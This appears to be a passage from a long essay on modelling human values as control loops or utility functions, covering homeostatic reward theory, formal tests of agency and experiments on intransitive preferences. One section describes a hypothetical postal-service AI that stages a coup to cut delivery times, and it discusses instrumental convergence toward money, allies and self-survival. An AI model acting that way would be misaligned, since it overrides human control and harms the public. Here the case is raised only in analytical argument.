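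Slime Mold Time Mold think that happiness then fades, so that 100 points today might leave 50 tomorrow and 25 the day after. At that rate, someone who gained 20 points every day would settle at 40, because each day's gain would replace what she had lost. Someone gains almost no happiness if her every need is met immediately, and they say this is why the idle rich often find life pointless. They also suggest that sleep deprivation may relieve some cases of depression because it creates a very large error. To support the general idea, they quote reports that psychiatric admissions fell during the Blitz. But the passage they quote also includes a different explanation from the psychologist H. A. Lyons, who studied the riots in Northern Ireland. He thought that men in a peaceful county became more depressed because they couldn't help their society by taking part.

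An AI system would act differently under the two versions. It would send a car to fetch the hiker if it aimed to keep her errors small, but it might leave her in the snow for another hour if it aimed to produce the largest correction. She might object to both, because she planned the walk and the arrival herself.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on the brain, thinks that Slime Mold Time Mold confuse happiness, which is a mood, with pleasure, and that only some pleasures come from correcting an imbalance. A brownie sundae might correct a shortage of sugar, salt and fat, but their account would also need shortages of beautiful views, laughter and heroin to explain why people enjoy views, jokes and heroin. Byrnes prefers to say that pleasure signals that something good is happening, and that correcting an imbalance is one important case. This leaves open what the brain counts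 as good, but avoids inventing a shortage for every pleasure. He also doubts that an easy life leads to depression, since episodes often follow a misfortune such as a death in the family.

Anger is hard to explain under the other half of the theory, which says that emotions are error signals and that successful behaviour drives them to zero. Byrnes observes that angry people tend to think of more reasons to be angry, and anxious people dwell on everything that could go wrong. In the theory's terms, they are increasing the error instead of correcting it. The podcast host Spencer Greenberg put a similar objection to Slime Mold Time Mold in Clearer Thinking's *A new paradigm for psychology research* (2025), saying that two people in a quarrel often make each other angrier until they fight. They replied that anger does go to zero eventually. But a process can do that without a set point, as a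 fire does when it burns out. They conceded that anger was "one of the worst fits" for their model, and that awe might also be a separate kind of thing. They also suggested that happiness may depend on how far a correction exceeds what the person expected, since a good sandwich brings little joy to someone who eats it every day.

The account explains most where researchers can measure how far someone is from a set point before they measure the pleasure. Slime Mold Time Mold put the target for the concentration of human blood at around 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. A researcher could measure how far a person's blood is above this range, give her water and ask how much she enjoyed it. If people who were further above the range didn't enjoy the water more, that would count against the theory. Nobody has a comparable measure for a shortage of views or laughter. A researcher could show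 that people enjoy a view more after a month in a windowless room, but any theory on which people like change would also predict that.

Greenberg asked whether control theory might be flexible enough to describe anything. He compared it to the claim that people are Turing machines, abstract computers that can run any program, which still leaves us to find the program. Slime Mold Time Mold answered that their idea, by contrast, leads to definite questions, such as how many governors there are and what their set points are. They said that paradigms can't be disproven, and that they wouldn't be disappointed if a century of research following theirs found no control systems in the mind. That is a reasonable attitude for psychologists choosing what to study next, but an AI system that took people's set points to be their values would need the set points to exist and to know what they were.

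## Accounts in which control loops supply goals to planning

Byrnes thinks that many of the brain's feedback loops influence behaviour without selecting actions. Innate circuits make some states feel good and others feel bad, and a separate system, which learns about the world, works out how to reach the good ones. A thermostat's error signal switches on a furnace, but Byrnes thinks an error signal in the brain mostly makes something unpleasant, and the person has to work out how to deal with it.

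*Re SMTM*, a reply to Slime Mold Time Mold, uses the example of a full bladder. Stretch sensors send signals to a circuit deep in the brain. This circuit probably has some direct effects that need no thought, such as relaxing the bladder wall. It also produces an unpleasant conscious feeling and keeps drawing the person's attention back to it, so she looks for a toilet. The reflex is innate, but to find a toilet in an unfamiliar railway station she has to use what she has learned about stations, signs and asking for directions.

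The signals from one circuit can conflict. An anxious person finds it unpleasant to think about possible disasters, which gives her a reason to stop, but another signal keeps drawing her attention back to them. What she thinks about most is therefore a poor guide to what she wants to think about.

Slime Mold Time Mold's governors vote on actions directly. In Byrnes's account, they contribute to a reward signal, which guides voluntary behaviour. When a plan comes to mind, the brain guesses how good it is, and the person acts on it only if the guess is favourable. This explains why people who are slightly hungry don't bother to go out for a meal, which Slime Mold Time Mold explained with a gate that blocks weak votes. Staying at home to watch television is also a plan, and slight hunger isn't enough to outweigh the effort it saves.

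### How innate circuits respond to learned ideas

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and the striatum, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It follows rules fixed mostly by evolution and produces the reward signals from which the learning subsystem learns.

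When a scientist makes a mistake in front of someone she admires, her shame comes largely from the steering subsystem, even though that subsystem has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. To explain how this is possible, Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict how the steering subsystem is about to react. One might predict goosebumps, another tears, and another how rewarding a thought will be overall. Each starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem and keeps those that improve its predictions. Neurons that came to represent "a scientist I admire" during her lifetime can therefore become connected to a reaction that evolved long before there were scientists.

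The essay offers some evidence for the division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which makes sense if evolution put detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that people have Thought Assessors, and according to Asterisk, the details are far from validated.

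If the theory is right, a map of the innate circuits would not show what a person wants. Two people could have identical circuits for shame and feel ashamed of opposite things, because they learned different ideas about what other people admire.

### Hunger without a clear set point

The best-studied circuit of this kind is the AgRP/NPY neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that help to produce hunger. Its inputs and outputs are too varied for it to look much like a thermostat. Among the inputs Byrnes lists, ghrelin from an empty stomach excites the neurons, while peptide YY from a full gut and leptin from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons affect how much pain an animal tolerates and how much energy it burns to stay warm, and they probably contribute to the feeling of hunger and make eating seem good.

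This is feedback, because eating changes the signals that led to it. But according to Byrnes, the system doesn't quite have a set point, a comparator and an error signal. When someone has skipped lunch but has plenty of body fat, these neurons receive conflicting inputs, and there is no single sensed quantity to compare with a target.

Byrnes points to research on "settling points" as an alternative. In a basin with a running tap and a hole in the bottom, water drains faster as it gets deeper, so the level settles where the outflow matches the inflow. Nothing in the basin represents that level as a target, and opening the tap further makes the water settle higher. Body weight might likewise settle higher when food becomes cheaper. If so, an AI system that mistook a person's steady weight for her set point would help her maintain a weight she never aimed for.

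### Two tests for a pure control theory

Byrnes sometimes doesn't drink water so that he won't need the toilet later. It is hard to see how a control loop for the bladder could cause this, because its error is zero when he decides not to drink. If each loop acted only on its present error, his thirst would make him drink.

He adds that he may have misunderstood the theory. Slime Mold Time Mold's preferred voting rule does answer his example, because it lets the bladder governor vote against the drink if it predicts that the drink will cause an error later. The example therefore refutes a simpler theory than theirs.

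But it also shows how much knowledge the governor needs. To turn down coffee before a three-hour coach journey, a person has to predict that the coach has no toilet and won't stop. Either every governor has its own knowledge of coaches or they all use the same model of the world. A shared model seems more likely, since people also know many things unrelated to any particular governor, such as how to spell. Slime Mold Time Mold's own mouse already had something like a shared model, since its two temperature governors used the same knowledge of the levers. If one model predicts the results and the governors rate them, the main remaining disagreement is whether the brain combines the ratings into a reward signal or counts them as votes.

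The other test is about planning over years, and is a response to a claim about AI. Slime Mold Time Mold recommend that anyone building an AI should make it "cybernetic", like a human being, because a system that tries to bring an error to zero has nothing left to do once it succeeds. They imagine an AI that the US Postal Service has designed to minimise delivery times. It might stage a coup to stop people from sending packages, but would then be content to go to sleep. They also write, in a sentence that Byrnes quotes, that "instrumental convergence is not a problem for cybernetic agents". Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as money, allies and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal.

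Byrnes offers Joe as a counterexample. Joe runs a start-up and builds robots in his garage. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder both of his young children exactly ten years from today. Joe will try to earn money for guards and make friends with the police chief and local officials. He will also try to stay alive until then and learn whatever might help. He will even avoid LSD and Buddhist enlightenment if he hears that they would make him more content to let the world be as it is, because he would then be less likely to save his children.

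Joe is human, so on Slime Mold Time Mold's theory he is a cybernetic agent, yet he does everything instrumental convergence predicts. Joe's case is invented, but parents who save for eighteen years to pay for a child's education do the same on a smaller scale. Joe can't have learned his plan by trial and error, because he will face the threat only once. A loop that compared his children's present safety with a target would register no error.

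Even if such systems eventually stop, as Joe might when the day has passed and the postal system does when it goes inactive, the postal system has already staged a coup by then. It might not stop at all if it also had goals for future delivery times, since it would then have a reason to keep guarding the post offices in case somebody tried to send a package tomorrow. Hunger also returns after it is satisfied, so Byrnes still wants another meal after eating about 40,000.

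In his view, innate social and moral drives keep most people from grabbing power by leading them to respect norms and want to belong. Having feedback loops isn't enough, since Hitler and Stalin had them too. The safety of a brain-like AI system therefore depends on which drives its designers give it.

Joe's case also shows why it is hard to infer someone's goals from his behaviour. A person who watched him for a year without knowing about the threat might conclude that he loved money and influence. Even someone who knew all his innate drives would not find "keep the children alive on a particular date" among them, because he has to form that goal from what he loves and what he knows.

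### Reward as movement towards a set point

Slime Mold Time Mold also argue against the idea that the brain represents value. They point out that a glass of water is worth a lot in the desert and very little on the shore of a lake. Byrnes answers that this is a problem only if value is a property of the water, since a value signal in the brain can depend on how thirsty the person is.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already turned this idea into mathematics. They begin with the state of the body. Let *h* be an animal's energy level and *h*\* its set point. The drive *D* is the distance between them, which in the simplest case is

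*D*(*h*) = |*h*\* − *h*|.

The reward for a meal that adds *k* to the energy level is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h* + *k*).

Suppose the set point is 70 and a meal always adds 20. For an animal at 40, the meal reduces the distance to the set point from 30 to 10, so the reward is 20. An animal at 60 goes from 10 below the set point to 10 above it, so the reward is 0. An animal at 70 ends up 20 above the set point, so the reward is −20. The theory also predicts that a bigger meal can be less rewarding than a smaller one. For example, an animal at 60 would get a reward of 10 from half the meal but 0 from the whole meal.

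With several needs, each has its own set point, and the drive combines the distances:

*D* = (Σ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*).

Keramati and Gutkin show that this formula reproduces several facts about animals if *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, the drive from hunger alone is the square of the distance. The meal is then worth 900 − 100 = 800 to an animal at 40 and 2,500 − 900 = 1,600 to one at 20, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the animal at 40 is also 40 units short of water, the value of the meal falls from 800 to about 233, which fits the observation that one strong need reduces interest in satisfying others. The formula also predicts that the animal will avoid risk. A coin toss between a meal of 10 and a meal of 30 is worth 700 on average to an animal at 40 that isn't thirsty, less than the 800 from a guaranteed meal of 20.

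Their main result concerns reward over time. They consider an animal that starts at some distance *D*₀ from its set point and eventually reaches it. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step. Adding up the rewards along the way gives

total discounted reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted distance from the set point.

*D*₀ is already fixed when the animal starts, so if γ is less than 1, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the animal starts 30 units away. Moving to 10 and then to 0 earns 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29. Drifting out to 40 and then returning to 0 earns less, −10 + 0.9 × 40 = 26.

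Without discounting, both routes yield 30, because the animal regains all the reward it lost by drifting away. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. This follows from their definition of reward as a change in distance. If the brain instead penalised the animal at every step for how far away it was, the direct route would yield more reward even without discounting.

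The result makes it harder to treat "agent" and "control system" as rival descriptions, because an animal that learned to maximise this reward would also regulate its body and so fit both. But the equation holds for any creature that meets the definitions, so it isn't evidence that real animals learn to maximise this reward.

Experiments provide some evidence for the theory. In one, which Keramati and Gutkin simulate, rats received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol. The alcohol lowered their body temperature sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A control loop that responds only after the temperature has changed could not do this, but a simulated animal that learned from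 the theory's reward did.

In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water into the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount straight into the stomach. But when they stopped drinking depended on the total amount of water they had received by either route. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses the taste and feel of food and drink to estimate how much they will help, and bases the reward on this estimate. Saccharin is rewarding because it tastes like something that contains energy, which makes the estimate too high, just as a candle held beside a thermostat makes its temperature reading too high. The theory does not settle whether somebody who drinks diet cola wants energy or sweetness.

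Tasty food adds a further ambiguity. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus *T* to the reward for very palatable food, whatever the state of the body. When the drive is the squared distance, this has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*k*), where *k* is the energy the meal supplies. A bonus of 400 on a meal that supplies 20 units makes an animal with a set point of 70 eat as though its set point were 80, or as though it underestimated its energy level by 10. A person who overeats might therefore enjoy the taste, need more food or misjudge how full she is, and the equations would predict the same meals in each case.

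One question about Wentworth and Lorell's account of values was whether rats that dislike salt until they run short of it have changed their values. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the answer is that the rats' set point for salt stays the same and only the reward changes. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to this appetite. But Keramati and Gutkin limit the theory to rewards for which the body has a regulatory system. In 2014 they said they didn't know how to extend it to social rewards or the pleasure of novelty, which account for much of what people care about.

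### What it would take to prove a drive

Research on mice has since found a regulatory system for at least one social reward. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sisters that had shared a cage and kept them alone for up to five days. When the mice met again, they spent more time together than usual, and this rebound was stronger the longer they had been apart. In one strain, an hour together made up for five days alone.

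The researchers then recorded from neurons in a part of the hypothalamus. One group of cells was active while a mouse was alone, fell quiet soon after a companion arrived and became active again when the companion left. Another group did the reverse. When Liu and colleagues used light to switch on the first group in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. Mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, which suggests that activity in these cells is unpleasant. Switching the cells off in isolated mice weakened the rebound.

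Before he accepts that a drive exists, Byrnes wants a specific hypothesis like this one about which cells do what, so that researchers can check it. He says the loneliness circuit and the research on hunger neurons meet this standard, which he admits is high. He doesn't think experiments on preferences can usually replace such a hypothesis. If people who lack iodine preferred iodised salt, they might have an innate drive for iodine, or they might have learned over the years that they feel better after eating that salt. A negative result wouldn't rule out a drive, since it might be weak or exist only in childhood.

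His caution is reasonable, but a value learner that waited for this standard of proof would know about very few human drives, because nobody can switch off groups of neurons in healthy people to find out whether they have a drive for status or fairness. The mouse study also doesn't show that the brain stores a target amount of company. The rebound shows that time spent alone creates a need and that company satisfies it, and both could be true without a stored target.

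### Plans that people learn from one another

All of these accounts assume that people have a general ability to plan and that their drives supply the goals. But people may get many of their plans ready-made from those around them. For example, a girl in her last year of school who visits universities and fills in application forms looks like she is pursuing a long-term goal, but she may never have compared a degree with the alternatives. She may be applying because her friends are, or because the kind of person she hopes to be would apply.

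On a strong version of this proposal, nearly all long-term planning consists of such socially learned patterns. Culture would still make the patterns look purposeful, because people whose habits work well tend to gain status and others copy their habits. After many generations, the surviving habits serve goals that no individual had to work out. Someone who wants to found a company, for example, can copy a whole role, including working hard, asking for help and telling everybody about her goals.

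Copying could also explain how people learn to act for distant rewards. Someone who phones a bakery on Monday to order a cake for Sunday enjoys it six days after the call. It is hard to see how that pleasure could strengthen the habit of phoning the bakery rather than everything else she did that week. She could have copied the habit from her parents instead. But a model of the world could also explain the call. If she knows that bakeries deliver what people order, she can imagine the cake when she phones on Monday and find the plan attractive.

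The strong version has more trouble explaining how people handle new situations. Joe has probably never met anyone who had ten years to prepare for a murder. He could borrow parts of his plan from films and from rich people who hire guards, but he would still have to choose the parts that suited his case and put them in order, which is a large part of what people mean by planning. The evidence for the strong version comes mainly from introspection and everyday examples like the school leaver. These make it plausible that people learn many of their plans from others, but not that they learn all of them that way.

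The weaker version fits well with Byrnes's theory. Asterisk includes social bonding and mimicry among the steering subsystem's instincts, so a plan could feel rewarding simply because admired people follow it. The plan's goal can then differ from the source of the reward. The girl fills out the forms to get a degree, but the reward may come from her parents' approval. An AI system that inferred her wants from the forms would work hard to get her into a university, even if she would be just as happy in a job that made her parents proud.

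## Formal tests of whether a controller is an agent

The school leaver's application forms would look the same whether she had compared several careers or copied her friends. Researchers have tried to define agency precisely enough to distinguish such cases, which is hard because a control loop and an agent can behave in exactly the same way.

### Writing a set point as a utility function

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats a program that forecasts rewards as an agent. The program's utility is the negative squared difference between its forecast and the actual reward, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and any other scores less.

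We can turn any set point into a utility function by taking the negative of the squared difference between it and the perceived value. The woman in the shed wants 20 degrees, so when she perceives a temperature of *p*, her utility is −(20 − *p*)². That is 0 at 20 degrees, −4 at 18 and −9 at 17.

Her loop doesn't quite maximise this. When it was 5 degrees outside, a gain of 50 brought the shed to 19.7 degrees, whereas a maximiser would have added the last 0.3. But heating usually costs something. Let *o* again be the number of degrees that the heater adds and *G* the gain, and let the utility be

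*U* = −(20 − *p*)² − *o*²/*G*.

Each degree of heating raises *p* by one degree, so *U* is highest where the benefit of slightly more heating equals the penalty for it, or 2(20 − *p*) = 2*o*/*G*. Rearranging gives *o* = *G*(20 − *p*), which is the rule the loop follows. With a gain of 50, the loop's 14.7 degrees of heating give *U* = −4.41, while the full 15 degrees would give −4.50.

On this reading, a high gain means that she minds the cost of heating very little compared with the cold. We can't tell from records of the weather and the heater whether she weighs the two or just turns the dial in proportion to how cold she feels. As with the resident's heating dial, a rise in the price of electricity could reveal which she does. If the cost term tripled, the maximiser would let the shed settle at 19.2 degrees, while the loop would still hold it at 19.7.

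### A utility function for any behaviour

A system doesn't even need a set point to have a utility function. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), shows that every policy maximises one. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

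If a reward function gives a policy one point for every step that follows it, any other policy earns less. Under such a function, a machine that twitches left on odd seconds and right on even ones gets full marks for twitching on schedule, and it would lose points if it stopped to do something useful.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't exclude this function. Most of its axioms are about gambles, and Shah's observer never sees the machine choose between gambles. If every action has one known result, the axioms only require transitive preferences, and ranking whatever the machine does above everything else meets that requirement. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any record of past behaviour fits a coherent agent, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

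Shah argued against the idea that a very intelligent AI system must pursue goals because it must maximise expected utility. Ronny Fernandez, in his *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, holds that coherence arguments do give some reason to expect goal-directed systems, which is a weaker claim than that every coherent system has goals.

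Shah's construction makes the claim that a person has a utility function nearly empty. To write down the function, one must already know what the person would do after every possible history, so it can't predict anything new. It also fails Dennett's test because, unlike the shed's set point and gain, it doesn't shorten the description of the person's behaviour.

The claim becomes informative if one limits which utility functions count. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers only functions of the state at some final time. Suppose a woman could reach either the office or the park by nine o'clock, whether she starts from the station or the bridge. She would go to the office from the station, but to the park from the bridge. If utility depends only on where she is at nine, no utility function fits both choices unless she values the two places equally. A utility function over whole histories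 can fit both by rewarding going to the office from the station and to the park from the bridge.

One also has to exclude functions that value every ending equally, since every policy maximises those. The limit can also be too strict. If she likes the walk from the bridge to the park, her choices make sense, but a function that depends only on the outcome at nine o'clock leaves the walk out. Choosing a limit therefore requires a claim about what people can care about, and the theorem doesn't supply one.

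### Comparing options and acting once

Another approach is to look at how a system arrives at its actions. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides what people call optimisation into selection and control. A selection process tries options one at a time and evaluates each, and only its final choice matters. For example, a program may try many combinations of weights for a neural network before it settles on one.

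A control process gets a single attempt, so it can't try several courses of action and keep the best one. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer by its sensors as it flies, and each turn affects which turns remain possible.

"Control" here covers more than feedback loops with a set point. A chess program in a match is also a control process, because it can't take back its moves. It chooses each move by examining many continuations, so the controller contains a selection process. Demski says this is the best known way to build a very powerful controller, and that such a system seems clearly agent-like.

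A thermostat does no internal search. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats, since no single part of a plant seems to represent a target, yet plants achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is but still calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. He thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before a chess program in this sequence, but he doesn't say exactly where.

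The options need not exist outside the system's model. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that builds on Demski's, emphasises that much of selection can happen in the mind, as when someone compares designs for a house before building it. Similarly, a woman who imagines life as a nurse and as an accountant when choosing a career is selecting between them, although she will live only one. Her choice depends on how accurate her model is, and nursing may be nothing like what she imagined.

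The distinction also affects what an observer can measure. A selection process has an explicit list of options and an explicit score, so an observer can compare its output with an option picked at random. For a control process, the observer has to decide what else could have happened, and the process may not contain a utility function. Demski writes that in this case one can measure success by various utility functions, but none is the correct one. Steiner reached a similar conclusion from the blocked vents.

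Demski isn't satisfied with his own distinction between selection and control. He considers defining selection as optimisation in which only the end result counts, and control as optimisation in which every step counts. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it is obviously selection but has no end result that the earlier steps merely prepared for. He also considers that the two words may describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system. A chess program, for example, is worth analysing both ways.

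### Betting on an agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, don't look inside the system at all. They compare two kinds of explanation for the same inputs and outputs. A "device" explanation is a rule that maps what the system senses directly to what it does. An "agent" explanation consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Each kind of explanation gives some probability to the observed behaviour. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

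P(agent, given the behaviour) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device),

where *M*_agent is the probability that the agent explanations, taken together, give to the behaviour, and *M*_device is the same for the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The device model learns the rule from the observed moves. When a situation first comes up, the model gives each move a probability of 1/4. The second time, it gives 2/5 to the move made the first time, and if that move is repeated, it gives it 3/6 the third time. An agent could have any one of the four balloons as its goal, and they averaged over possible error rates.

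The table gives a penalty for each explanation, where lower is better. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the explanation gave to the path.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
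| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.9 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The random moves are hard to explain as the work of either an agent or a device, and the device explanation is favoured with a probability of only 92%.

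The path that changes direction is the most relevant to people. Its agent penalty is 30.3 only because the model allows the agent to switch goals. With one fixed goal the penalty is 92.1, and the device explanation has the lower penalty. By the same reasoning, somebody who trains as a lawyer and then becomes a gardener looks like a poor agent unless the model allows her goal to change. But a model that allowed a new goal at every step could fit almost anything, as Shah's function does. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by making a switch less probable as the path gets longer.

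The result for the wall-follower depends on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues admit that "it wants to avoid walls" is a natural description, but the only goals they listed were balloons. The result might have been closer if they had included avoiding walls. They accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative because the answer varies with the observer's background knowledge.

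The test's result also depends on how much computing power the devices are allowed. If the list of devices includes every possible program, some of those programs plan towards goals, so one can describe any agent as a device using a fixed number of extra bits. Over a long enough record, those extra bits hardly matter. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising each program for its running time, which would count against a device that has to simulate a planner.

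### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, so its behaviour is consistent with the goal of reducing the flow, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

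The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can set off to the left or the right, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so setting off to the right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and setting off to the left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, a mouse that has learned about the change will set off to the left.

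The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose where the mouse ends up no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese. If it then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Similarly, the school leaver's parents could convince her that they would be just as proud of her without a degree. If she then stopped caring about how to meet the entry requirements, she had been applying for their approval.

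Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents always choose the best policy for their goals, but people don't always do this. If the school leaver went on filling in forms, she might want a degree for its own sake, or she might just be used to the plan.

The answer can also depend on how much detail the model includes. The reward-forecasting program mentioned earlier is part of a larger system, in which another program picks the action with the best forecast. With every variable included, the method finds two agents, one whose goal is to forecast accurately and one whose goal is to follow the forecasts. With fewer variables, it finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. This resembles Steiner's claim about people, but in a much simpler system.

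### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. It measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The goal-based prediction uses the Boltzmann formula, with the value of β that predicts the system best.

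For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. The average log probability of its moves is −0.50 under the best Boltzmann model and −0.69 under random guessing, and the score is the difference. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β makes up for it. A system that can't affect the goal always scores 0.

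When nobody knows the goal, one can take the best score over a class of utility functions. This class has to be limited because, if it included the function Shah constructed, the twitching machine would get the maximum score.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they mention that one could give it a negative score instead. Oddly, if someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, so that it cooled the house whenever the house was already too cold, the measure would give the thermostat as high a score as before.

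Scores also add up over decisions. A thermostat that makes a thousand correct on-off decisions could score 693, while a woman who makes ten career choices among five options each could score at most 16. The measure is therefore better for comparing possible goals for one system than for deciding which of two very different systems is more of an agent.

### A thermostat, a sweating body and a career

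A thermostat doesn't compare options, so it is a control process without selection. Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge" between agent and non-agent, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. It isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would keep switching on the heater even if the heater started cooling the house. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known the heater would cool the house, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

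Whether a person's temperature regulation counts as an agent depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Someone in a steam room keeps sweating even though the sweat can't evaporate and so barely cools her, which is the same failure the thermostat showed. But she can also walk out, and if the door were locked she would look for another one. Learning makes the boundary harder to draw. Keramati and Gutkin's rats learned to warm themselves before an injection that would cool them, so at least some of the body's regulation changes according to the effect it will have, if learning counts as part of the system.

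It isn't obvious which of Orseau and colleagues' explanations would be better here. "She keeps her body near 37 degrees" covers sweating, shivering and much else in a few words, but it doesn't predict which response will come first, which a list of reflexes and their thresholds could do.

A woman who plans her career by imagining several possible lives passes all the tests most easily. She compares options, and her goal of becoming a nurse can explain years of courses, night shifts and moves between cities that no short list of reactions would predict. She would also change her plans if nursing degrees stopped leading to jobs. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to test whether people adapt like this, because you can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed.

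The tests give the most conflicting results for systems shaped by a search they didn't carry out themselves. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which was shaped by search during training and plays well even without looking ahead. Describing the network as wanting to win is far shorter than listing its weights, so it looks like an agent from the outside. But without look-ahead it doesn't compare possible continuations, and it wouldn't adapt if the rules changed after training.

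A school leaver who copies her friends is in a similar position, except that other people did the search. Her application forms fit the goal of getting a degree, so she may look like an agent to anyone who sees only the forms, although she hasn't compared any options. To test whether she would adapt, someone could tell her that employers no longer care about degrees and see whether she still applies when all her friends do.

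## Experiments on how people choose, regulate and plan

The strict form of the agent model says that a person has a utility function, which implies that her preferences are transitive. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C. This prediction is easier to test in a laboratory than the school leaver's reaction to bad news about degrees.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

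Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce such circles on purpose, using five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the list lowers the prize by 25 cents and adds one twenty-fourth to the chance of winning. The cards gave the prizes in figures but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences and take the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours on the list, but to go by the chances when the gambles were far apart. An employer might similarly hire the more experienced applicant when two intelligence test scores are within three points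 of each other, and the more intelligent applicant when the gap is larger.

Eight of the eighteen Harvard students who came to a preliminary session showed signs of the pattern. They returned for five weekly sessions, in which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but he also chose e over a 85% of the time. The majority choices of six students contained a circle, and Tversky's statistical test rejected chance as an explanation for five of them.

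The students didn't know they were doing this. One described his rule almost exactly as Tversky had predicted it. When the experimenter asked whether it might lead to circular choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." After the experimenter explained transitivity, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, so a value learner that asked them would have got the wrong answer.

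The circles also depended on which gambles the students were offered. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these five gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning differed twice as much between neighbouring gambles. Tversky was testing whether circles could occur reliably and was not trying to measure how common they are in ordinary life.

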